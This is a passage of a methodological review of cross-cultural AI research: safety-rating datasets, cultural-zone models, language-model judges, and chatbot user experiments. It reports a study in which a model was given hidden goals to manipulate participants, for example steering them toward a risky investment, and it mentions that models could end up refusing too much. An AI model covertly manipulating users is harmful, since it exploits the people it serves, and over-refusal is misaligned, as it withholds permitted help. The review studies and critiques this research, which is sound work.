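Severity included Indonesia, but it asked about general topics, so it can't show how Indonesians would judge a chatbot's advice about defying one's parents.

### Sorting the raters by culture

Saakyan and colleagues assigned each rater to a cultural zone on the 2023 Inglehart–Welzel map. They preferred the map to Hofstede's dimensions because it draws on the World Values Survey, which repeats its interviews, whereas nobody has updated Hofstede's scores in comparable waves. The map is therefore probably more current, but they fitted no models with Hofstede's scores, so their study doesn't show that the map predicts safety ratings better.

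The map also omits some countries, so the analysis excluded people from them. It lost all 234 of D3CODE's raters from the United Arab Emirates, as well as PRISM participants born in countries such as Jamaica and Sri Lanka.

When a dataset offered several country proxies, Saakyan and colleagues preferred country of birth or longest residence to country of current residence. They also preferred birth to nationality, because people with two passports may report whichever one earns them more on crowdwork websites. The data partly support these choices. In DIVE, zones based on birth predicted ratings (p = 0.003) but zones based on nationality didn't (p = 0.344). In PRISM, birth did only slightly better than residence. D3CODE recorded only residence and CREHate recorded only nationality, so their results use the less preferred proxies.

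### Whether culture adds anything to age, gender and ethnicity

A simple comparison of average ratings could mistake a difference in age or gender for one in culture. Saakyan and colleagues therefore used multilevel models, which for ratings on a scale have this form:

rating = overall average + cultural zone + age, gender and ethnicity + rater's strictness + item's severity + error

The rater's strictness is how much higher or lower their ratings tend to be than the rest of the formula predicts. If cultural zone partly explains why some raters are stricter than others, adding it to the model leaves less variation in strictness unexplained. Saakyan and colleagues fitted each model with and without the zone, then tested whether the zone improved the fit by more than chance would.

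| Dataset | Reduction in rater variance from adding zone | Significantly better fit? | Ethnicity in the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CulturalFrames | 18.5% | Yes | No |
| DICES-990 | 6.5% | Yes | Yes |
| D3CODE | 4.8% | Yes | No |
| Severity | 3.2% | Yes | Yes |
| NLPositionality | 2.1% | No | Yes |
| CREHate | 1.1% | Yes | Yes |
| PRISM | 1.1% | Yes | Yes |
| DIVE | −0.3% | No | Yes |

Zone improved the fit in six of the eight datasets, and the average reduction in rater variance was 4.64%. The average falls to about 2.7% without CulturalFrames, which had a reduction of 18.5%. Each national group in CulturalFrames judged different images, so its reduction may partly reflect an image generator that stereotypes some countries more than others.

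Missing ethnicity data make the remaining effect harder to interpret. In D3CODE, "beyond demographics" means only beyond age and gender. In the six datasets that recorded ethnicity, the average reduction was about 2.3%. In DIVE, zone initially predicted ratings but added nothing once the model included ethnicity, age and gender. All of DIVE's raters lived in Britain or the United States, where ethnicity and family origin overlap heavily. Controlling for ethnicity may therefore remove some real cultural influence, while leaving it out may attribute other effects, such as those of experiencing racism, to culture. These datasets can't fully separate cultural influence from those other effects.

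It is also unclear whether zones matter because of the values on the map. In PRISM, zones predicted safety ratings, but countries' positions on the map's two axes did not predict them. Zones also reflect history and religion, and these, rather than the values, could affect how people judge a chatbot.

### How large the effect is

The 4.64% is a share of the variance between raters, which is only part of the variation in ratings. In D3CODE, differences in raters' strictness account for about 22% of all the variation. The rest comes from the comments, their topics and unexplained variation. A 4.8% reduction in that 22% is about 1% of the total.

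An earlier analysis of the same data, *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2023), attributed 39.5% of the variance to individuals, 2.9% to countries and 0.7% to regions. The two analyses divide the variance differently, but in both, a rater's country is a poor predictor of how that person will rate a particular comment.

Some groups still differ noticeably. In Saakyan and colleagues' model of D3CODE, raters in the African-Islamic zone scored comments 0.49 points higher on average than raters in the Confucian zone. That is about 0.77 standard deviations of rater strictness, so a random African-Islamic zone rater would be stricter than a random Confucian zone rater about 71% of the time. A company that replaced all its raters from one zone with raters from the other would label many borderline comments differently.

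Davani and colleagues also asked raters about their moral values. People who cared more than their compatriots about preventing harm to others gave slightly higher offensiveness scores, by 0.14 points for each point on the five-point values scale. A one-point increase in a country's average on that scale was associated with scores 0.27 points higher, but this wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.087). These results are weak evidence for the study's conclusion that individual values matter more than national ones, because the national estimate is almost twice as large, and its uncertainty comes mainly from having only 21 countries.

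### Items that only one group considers unsafe

Raters could disagree strongly about a few items even if the average effect is small. To look for such items, Saakyan and colleagues divided raters by the map's four quadrants and called an item *culturally sensitive* if exactly one quadrant would probably judge it unsafe. Without raters from that quadrant, the item would pass as safe.

One of their examples from D3CODE is an angry comment about the Roman Catholic Church. None of the eight raters from the secular, self-expression quadrant found it unsafe, but all five from the traditional, self-expression quadrant did. The score takes three steps:

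1. Start by treating every possible share of people who would find the comment unsafe, from 0 to 100%, as equally likely. Then update on the votes.
2. Calculate the probability that a majority in each quadrant would find it unsafe. After 0 votes out of 8, this is 0.5⁹, or about 0.002. After 5 out of 5, it is 1 − 0.5⁶, or about 0.984.
3. Multiply the probability for the objecting quadrant by the probability that the other has no such majority: 0.984 × (1 − 0.002) ≈ 0.98.

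An item counts as culturally sensitive if its score is above 0.5. Between 10.9% and 13.9% of items met this criterion in the four datasets with many usable items, and the average over six datasets was roughly 10%. Raising the threshold to 0.7 reduced the average to about 3%, and raising it to 0.9 reduced it to 0.4%.

#### How many would occur by chance

A quadrant needed only three raters to count, so some apparent cultural disagreements must be due to chance in who rated the item. The table shows how often this would happen if two quadrants had three raters each and the same views.

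| Share of people in both quadrants who find the item unsafe | Flagged by chance at 0.5 | Flagged by chance at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4% | 0.1% |
| 20% | 11% | 0.8% |
| 30% | 17% | 2% |
| 50% | 22% | 3% |

Chance alone could therefore produce a rate of about 10% at the lower threshold. A few more raters wouldn't solve the problem. With eight raters in one quadrant and five in the other, as in the example about the Church, chance would flag 23% of items that divide both quadrants evenly. D3CODE is especially prone to these false alarms because Davani and colleagues chose half of its comments to provoke disagreement. False alarms are much rarer when three or four quadrants have enough raters, since all but one of those quadrants must lean towards "safe".

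The results suggest that the disagreements aren't all due to chance. In DICES-990, only the Indian raters judged 107 of the items unsafe, and only the Americans judged another 23 unsafe, whereas chance would tend to divide them more evenly. In D3CODE, raters in the traditional, survival quadrant were the only ones to object to 289 of the 485 sensitive items. To estimate how many of the 485 aren't due to chance, researchers could shuffle raters randomly between quadrants, recount the sensitive items and subtract the new count from 485.

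Even when a disagreement is real, a developer still has to decide what to do about it. In an example from CREHate, 11 of 15 raters from the secular, self-expression quadrant objected to a post praising Uganda for fighting homosexuality, compared with 1 of 5 from the secular, survival quadrant. Blocking every post that raters in any quadrant object to would remove this one, but also the complaint about the Catholic Church. Saakyan and colleagues acknowledge that always siding with the group that objects could lead to censorship and models that refuse too much.

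### Groups that join unlike countries

CREHate shows that broad groups can hide differences between countries. Its raters came from five countries but only two zones, because the map's "West & South Asia" zone combines Singapore with South Africa. Before the model included demographic traits, zone had no significant effect. Quadrant, which separates the two countries, had a significant effect (p = 0.002). Compared with raters from the quadrant of Britain, Australia and the United States, raters from Singapore's quadrant had about 32% higher odds of calling a post hateful, while those from South Africa's quadrant hardly differed.

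This also casts doubt on whether CREHate belongs among the six datasets where zone added information beyond demographics. Zone became significant only after the model included ethnicity. Black raters were less likely to call posts hateful, and many of them were probably South African, so including ethnicity may simply have separated South African raters from Singaporean ones.

The groups in DICES-990 have the opposite problem, because its two "quadrants" are the United States and India, so the results could reflect any difference between the two countries. The comparison is useful to a company operating in both, but it is weak evidence of whether Nigerians or Egyptians, who also live in traditional, survival-oriented countries, would agree with the Indian raters.

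D3CODE's Chinese raters show how much one national sample can affect the results for a group of countries. They gave the lowest offensiveness scores of any country, and two-thirds of them were aged 30 to 50, a much larger share than elsewhere. Davani and colleagues couldn't tell whether the low scores came from Chinese norms or from an unusual pool of raters. A country's cultural similarity to the United States was not significantly related to its scores when China was included (p = 0.18), but when China was excluded, raters in more similar countries gave significantly lower scores (p = 0.005).

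The Chinese sample may also have distorted a result about gender. Saakyan and colleagues found that the effects of demographic traits varied between zones in only one dataset, D3CODE. Women's offensiveness scores were 0.26 points higher than men's in the English-speaking zone but 0.28 points lower in the Confucian zone. But 62.5% of the Chinese raters were women and 70% of the Japanese raters were men, so part of the apparent gender difference in the Confucian zone may be a difference between China and Japan.

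Another check is whether people in a group agree with one another more than with outsiders. Davani and colleagues found this in sub-Saharan Africa and in North America, but not in their "Sinosphere" region, which combines China, Japan, South Korea and Vietnam. Researchers should run this check before treating a region, zone or quadrant as having a shared view, and should also report results for each country.

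### Models as substitutes for raters

Recruiting people in many countries is expensive, so developers increasingly use language models as judges. Saakyan and colleagues tested whether four models could predict how each quadrant would judge 7,119 items from D3CODE, CREHate and DICES-990. They trained two small models, DeBERTa-Large and Gemma 3 4B, on part of the human ratings. They prompted the other two, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 Nano, with a description of the map's values and instructions to answer as people from each quadrant.

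They scored the predictions by F1, which combines the share of unsafe items a model catches with how often it is right when it calls an item unsafe. Their baseline was a rule that calls everything unsafe, which gets an F1 of 0.67 when half of the items are unsafe. The models beat it on DICES-990 and CREHate but not consistently on D3CODE, the only one of the three datasets with ratings from all four quadrants. DICES-990 was an easy test because so few of its conversations were rated unsafe that the baseline scored only about 0.2 for American raters and 0.4 for Indian raters.

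These results are a good reason not to replace human raters with these models, but they are weaker evidence about what models in general can do. The two prompted models were small or fast versions set to low reasoning effort, and the human verdicts they had to predict often came from a handful of people. Raters within D3CODE's regions agreed at only 0.09 to 0.14, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A second group of people from the same quadrant might also have predicted the first group's verdicts poorly. Researchers could test this by setting aside some human raters and scoring them the same way as the models.

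Saakyan and colleagues are more optimistic about using models to choose which items people should rate. They trained DeBERTa and Gemma to distinguish culturally sensitive D3CODE comments from ones that every quadrant considered safe. The models scored 0.71 and 0.72, against a baseline of 0.67, and only Gemma's improvement was statistically significant (p = 0.044). The training also didn't carry over to CREHate or DICES-990. A company that used such a model to save money would still need people from each quadrant to rate a random sample of the items the model passed over, to check what it had missed.

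## Experiments with AI users in several countries

Raters can judge whether a chatbot's reply seems harmful, but finding out how it affects the person who receives it takes an experiment in which people use the chatbot. In one of the broadest such experiments so far, *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) had 3,500 people in ten countries chat with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The team chose the countries by cultural distance (CFst). Schimmelpfennig had earlier led the re-analysis that faulted Many Labs 2 for its narrow range of cultures.

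### Ten countries chosen by cultural distance

The first study recruited 200 people in the United States and 100 each in Germany, Japan, South Korea, India, Indonesia, Nigeria, Egypt, Mexico and Brazil. The team wanted a broad spread of CFst scores across five continents. It also planned a Chinese sample but dropped it because the model's API was blocked in China.

Participants chatted for about four minutes on everyday topics such as food, then rated the chatbot from 1 (completely machine-like) to 5 (completely humanlike). The countries fell into two clusters, with an average rating of 3.98 in Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil, and 3.29 in the United States, Germany, Japan and South Korea. The gap is a little over half a standard deviation, so individual ratings in the two clusters overlapped a great deal.

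Ratings tended to rise with cultural distance from the United States, but with only ten countries the correlation wasn't significant (r = 0.52, p = 0.127). The clusters fit wealth better than cultural distance. Germany and Brazil are almost equally far from the United States culturally but are in different clusters, while Japan is further away than Brazil but is in the same cluster as the United States. The four countries with the lowest ratings are the four richest of the ten. If wealth were unrelated to the ratings, the chance of this would be 1 in 210, although a pattern noticed after the fact deserves less weight than one predicted in advance.

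The ratings may also reflect how people habitually answer questionnaires. Seventy-five per cent of participants rated the chatbot as conscious when a question suggested it. When asked to explain in their own words what had made the chatbot seem human or not, fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness. More wrote about the flow of the conversation (32%) or how fast the chatbot replied (23%). Schimmelpfennig and colleagues used these answers to design their second study.

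### A more humanlike chatbot in six countries

The second study randomly assigned 2,400 people to one of four versions of the chatbot, which differed in design and sociability. The design was either plainly mechanical or humanlike, with a name, a human emoji, informal language and replies at varying speeds. Sociability was either low, with a factual tone, or high, with warmth and questions about the user.

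The team sampled 400 people in each of six countries: the United States, Germany, Japan, India, Egypt and Brazil. They explain that using fewer countries allowed a larger sample in each while keeping cultural diversity, but they give no rule for choosing these six. The set has three countries from each cluster, so it again divides into rich and poorer countries. It leaves out Indonesia and Nigeria, so it has no country from South-East Asia or sub-Saharan Africa.

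Across all six countries, people rated the version that was humanlike in both respects 0.39 points higher on human-likeness than the version that was humanlike in neither. They also sent it more messages. To measure trust, the researchers gave each person 100 points, worth real money, and let them send any number to the chatbot. The chatbot received triple that number and decided how many to return. People sent almost exactly the same number of points to both versions, and the sample was large enough to rule out an average effect of 0.2 standard deviations or more.

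This is good evidence that, on average across these six countries, a more humanlike style didn't make people stake more on the chatbot. It is weaker evidence about trust in advice, such as the trust a daughter places in a chatbot when she asks it whether to take a job overseas. The participants had been talking about subjects such as food, and they knew that the chatbot's goal was to maximise its own points.

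#### How much the national results can show

The humanlike design significantly increased perceived human-likeness in Brazil, Germany and the United States but not in Egypt, India or Japan, although the study's abstract reports an increase "across all sampled countries". These results are still compatible with the same effect in every country, because each version had only about 100 users per country. That was enough to detect an effect of 0.40 standard deviations with 80% power, but the overall effect was about 0.32. If the true effect were 0.32 everywhere, each country would have about a 62% chance of a significant result, and three or fewer of the six would reach significance about 41% of the time.

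Researchers have drawn the strongest conclusions from the contrast between Brazil and Japan. In Brazil, humanlike versions of the chatbot made people more willing to use it again, more engaged, more likely to see it as a friend and, by their own account, more trusting. In Japan, humanlike versions made people less willing to use it again, less likely to see it as a friend and less trusting. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest that Japanese users may notice inauthenticity more readily because they are familiar with humanlike machines.

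However, the reported Japanese backlash comes from only one version, which combined the humanlike design with low sociability. A chatbot with a human name, emojis and a cold manner might irritate people because its features clash, and the familiarity explanation doesn't predict that a warmer version would escape the backlash. The researchers also made 108 estimates (three versions, six outcomes and six countries), of which about five would be significant by chance. They rightly call the national results exploratory, but their conclusion that governance should adapt to each culture relies heavily on them.

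A direct test would compare the effect in Brazil with the effect in Japan. This comparison needs more people than testing either effect alone, because both estimates contain chance error. With 100 people per version in each country, the two effects would have to differ by about 0.56 standard deviations for the test to have 80% power.

### What random assignment can show

Within a country, random assignment makes the groups alike on average in everything except the chatbot they use. If Brazilians tend to choose high numbers on any scale, both groups do so, and the habit largely cancels when researchers subtract one group's average from the other's. The remaining difference is the chatbot's effect on the Brazilians who took part.

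Researchers can't randomly assign users a nationality, so if a chatbot affects Brazilian and Japanese users differently, the cause may be culture, income, experience with AI or how well the model writes Portuguese and Japanese. But they can assign a nationality to the model. In *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026), participants debated a controversial topic with a model introduced as either "DiscoveryAI" or "ZhengheAI", each with its own national affiliation. The model's persuasive power didn't depend on where people thought it came from. This design can isolate the effect of the label, but not show whether users from different countries are equally easy to persuade.

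#### Comparing outcomes instead of effects

An experiment can easily lose the benefit of random assignment when researchers compare countries, as Google DeepMind's test of its own Gemini 3 Pro shows. For *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) recruited 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. About two-thirds talked to a model with a hidden goal, such as winning their support for a policy or steering them towards a risky investment. The others read cards that favoured one side. The researchers then recorded whether people changed their minds, signed a petition or gave up part of a bonus.

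India differed significantly from Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons, and Akbulut and colleagues conclude that results on AI manipulation from one region may not hold in another. But these comparisons combined all participants in each country, including those who only read the cards. The invented figures below show why that matters.

| Country | Signed after reading cards | Signed after talking to the AI | Effect of the AI | Signed overall |
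|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 50% | 60% | +10 points | 57% |
| Britain | 20% | 30% | +10 points | 27% |

The overall rates differ by 30 points, although the AI has the same effect in both countries. The 22 differences could therefore come from how readily people sign petitions or give up money, rather than how easily an AI manipulates them. The tasks differed too. Indians might have judged a reform of farm subsidies, for example, and the bonus at stake in the policy task was ₹180 in India and £3 in Britain. Local topics make the task more realistic, but they give people in each country a different decision. The same data could be used to compare the AI's effect between countries, which would answer the question better.

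The team also doesn't explain why it chose these three countries, beyond noting that earlier work had mostly used British and American samples.

### Choosing groups because of a theory

#### Cooperation in Japan and the United States

For *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025) chose Japan and the United States as a most-similar pair. Both countries adopted AI early and develop much of it, but people in Japan are reportedly more inclined to believe that machines can have feelings. The researchers recruited 600 people in Japan in 2021 and compared them with 604 Americans from an earlier study.

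Participants played for money against a person or an AI. In the Trust game, the second player learned that the first had cooperated, then chose either 70 points for each player or 100 points for themselves and none for the first player. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players chose at the same time, and each could gain by exploiting a cooperative partner.

| Game and country | Cooperated with a person | Cooperated with an AI | Gap |
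|---|---|---|---|
| Trust game (second player), United States | 75% | 34% | 41 points |
| Trust game (second player), Japan | 66% | 56% | 10 points |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, United States | 49% | 36% | 13 points |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, Japan | 41% | 42% | −1 point |

Each country is compared with its own baseline, so a general difference in generosity between countries can't produce the result. Karpus and colleagues also tested directly whether the gap differed between the countries. It did in the Trust game (p = 0.006). In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a test limited to people who expected cooperation was inconclusive (p = 0.334).

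The evidence supports the claim that Japanese players exploited the AI less than Americans did, at least in the Trust game. It doesn't support the abstract's stronger claim that such exploitation is "absent in Japan", because the study had only 23% power to detect a gap of the size it observed in Japan. Assignment to a human or AI partner also wasn't entirely random, because the people paired with humans played first so that the AI could copy their rate of cooperation. The researchers acknowledge that language, economics or politics could explain the difference between countries. Both sets of data predate ChatGPT, and people may treat machines differently now.

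#### Testing the theory before the main study

In *How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI*, Ge, Xu and colleagues (2024) chose three groups to test a theory that European Americans tend to see themselves as separate from their surroundings, Chinese people tend to see themselves as connected to them, and African Americans combine both views. A pilot study first checked whether the groups differed. Participants chose a picture showing how much a person should ideally influence the environment, from 1 (the environment strongly influences the person) to 7 (the reverse). In the main study, different participants answered questions about their ideal AI on scales from 1 to 5.

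| Group | Person's ideal influence on the environment | Importance of controlling AI | Importance of connecting with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Americans | 4.47 | 4.21 | 2.61 |
| African Americans | 4.20 | 4.08 | 3.13 |
| Chinese | 3.62 | 3.72 | 3.81 |

Few AI studies check in this way that their groups differ on the suspected cause. Including African Americans also let the researchers compare them with European Americans in the same country, with both groups answering in English on the same survey platform. Translation therefore can't explain why African Americans cared more about connecting with AI. But the theory may not explain it either, because the pilot found no significant difference between these two groups on the suspected cause (p = 0.23).

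The comparison with China is harder to interpret. The Chinese participants in the main study were younger than the European Americans (32 on average, compared with 40), and more of them were men (70%, compared with 46%). The differences in the groups' answers remained after Ge and colleagues controlled for age, gender, income and familiarity with AI. But these controls can't separate the effect of nationality from that of language or survey platform, because the groups differed in all three. If the researchers had asked the main study's participants about their view of the self, they could have checked whether, within each group, people who felt more connected to their surroundings also wanted more connection with AI.

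A study of chatbot companionship by Folk, Wu and Heine used heritage in a similar way. According to PsyPost's *East Asians more open to chatbot companionship than Westerners*, it compared 675 students of East Asian and European descent in Canada, then adults in China, Japan and the United States. The Canadian comparison holds country of residence constant, but PsyPost notes that participants only imagined conversations with a chatbot.

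*AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email* (2026) observed how Japanese and American participants edited AI drafts written in either an indirect style, which leaves much to context, or a more explicit one. Japanese participants kept more of the indirect drafts than the explicit ones (scores of 0.904 and 0.869, where higher means they kept more). Americans kept slightly more of the explicit drafts (0.945 and 0.937), but this difference wasn't significant. They kept so much of both kinds of draft that the test had little room to detect a preference.

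### Selection in other recent studies

Many large experiments still recruit from only one country. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) randomised 8,412 people in one study and 10,317 in another, all living in Britain. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) recruited only people in the United States whose first language was English. In contrast, Lin and colleagues (2025, cited by Akbulut and colleagues) ran experiments in which AI persuaded voters in the United States, Canada and Poland.

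Research on companionship covers more countries, often with very few people in each. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) interviewed 16 young adults from seven countries about relationships with AI companions, and participants had to speak the native language of someone on the research team. *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026) found 22 people from at least 12 countries through snowball sampling, in which participants recruit people they know. Interviews can uncover experiences that a questionnaire would miss, but one or two people from a country can't show how it differs from others.

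*From Chatbots to Confidants* (Amat-Lefort, Yazan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 4,641 people about using AI for emotional support. The survey covered seven countries, reportedly chosen because they had the highest shares of visitors to ChatGPT: the United States, France, Spain, Britain, Italy, Germany and the Netherlands. The paper's own figures make this hard to believe. The seven shares add up to only about 34%, and the Netherlands has 1.1%. If no other country had more than 1.1%, the remaining 66% of visitors would have to come from at least 60 countries, with India and Brazil each supplying no more than the Netherlands.

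The survey found that 59% of British respondents had used AI for emotional support, compared with about 20% of French, German and Dutch respondents. Among users, country explained 4 to 6% of the variation in trust, perceived benefits and willingness to use it. The survey covered only seven rich Western countries, so that figure may well understate how much users differ between countries worldwide.

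#### Letting participants select themselves

*The Moral Machine experiment* (2018) recruited people through a website instead of selecting countries. Visitors decided whom a self-driving car should save in an unavoidable crash, and their 40 million decisions came from 233 countries and territories. The researchers found three broad clusters of countries. But the visitors had chosen to take part and, as PBS's *In a crash, should self-driving cars save passengers or pedestrians?* points out, needed internet access, so they may not represent their countries. More visitors wouldn't fix this, because if Egypt's visitors were mostly students, ten times as many would give a more precise estimate of what Egyptian students think, rather than Egyptians in general.

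Researchers can run larger studies with better samples, but this is expensive. *Homo cooperans* (2026) reports a cooperation game between people, played for money by 101,123 individuals in 125 countries. No experiment with AI users has come close to this coverage. With 125 countries, a study has 80% power to detect a true correlation of about 0.25, if the countries count as independent. In *Global Evidence on Cooperation*, Andre, Boneva and colleagues (2025) used nationally representative samples from 125 countries and found that cooperation was higher where national income was higher. A two-country study of cooperation with AI can't separate the influence of national income from that of culture.

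### Panels, translation and access to the model

The samples in Schimmelpfennig and colleagues' first study, which they describe as nationally representative, came from online panels and so can represent only people who are online and willing to take surveys. This leaves out a much larger share of adults in Nigeria than in Germany. The survey was in English in Nigeria and in Hindi in India, which excludes many people in both countries. If the Nigerians who took part are wealthier and more used to technology than other Nigerians, the study may make Nigeria look more like Germany than it is.

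Quality checks narrow the samples further. In the second study, the team kept 2,400 people and excluded 1,212, mostly for failing attention checks. It excluded 260 of them for unsuitable answers to open-ended questions, written after using the chatbot. If a dull version of the chatbot led more people to write careless answers, removing them would make the groups less alike and undo some of the benefit of random assignment. Exclusion rates can also differ by country. In the main study by Ge and colleagues, 89% of European Americans passed the attention checks, but only 66% of Chinese participants did. The researchers repeated the analysis with everyone included and got the same results. Any study of this kind could run the same check.

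Translating an experiment is harder than translating a survey, because the chatbot's style is part of what researchers are testing. A badly translated treatment affects only the people who receive it, unlike a badly translated question, which affects every group in a country. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues wrote the chatbot's instructions in English and had it chat in each local language. An instruction to be informal might produce friendly Portuguese but rude Japanese, and Japanese users could then react against the rudeness rather than the chatbot's humanlike qualities. People from every country tried the chatbot beforehand, which reduces this risk. Native speakers could also rate the published conversations for politeness and warmth without knowing which version of the chatbot produced them.

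Karpus and colleagues checked their Japanese instructions by translating key sections back into English with Google Translate. This can catch errors of meaning but may miss tone, since a polite sentence and a curt one can have the same English translation. Amat-Lefort and colleagues had native speakers review machine translations, which is a better safeguard when a survey asks about loneliness or trust.

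The lack of a Chinese sample had little effect on the range of CFst scores, because Egypt and Indonesia are both culturally further from the United States than China is. But it left out a country with more than a billion people, many of whom use chatbots that Americans rarely use. Ge and colleagues could include China because they asked about imaginary AI, but their results can't show how people behave with a real one. A team could instead test a Chinese model in China and an American model in the United States, but then any difference might come from the models. The team could also recruit Indonesians and randomly assign each of them to one of the two models, which would show how much the choice of model affects the results in at least one country.
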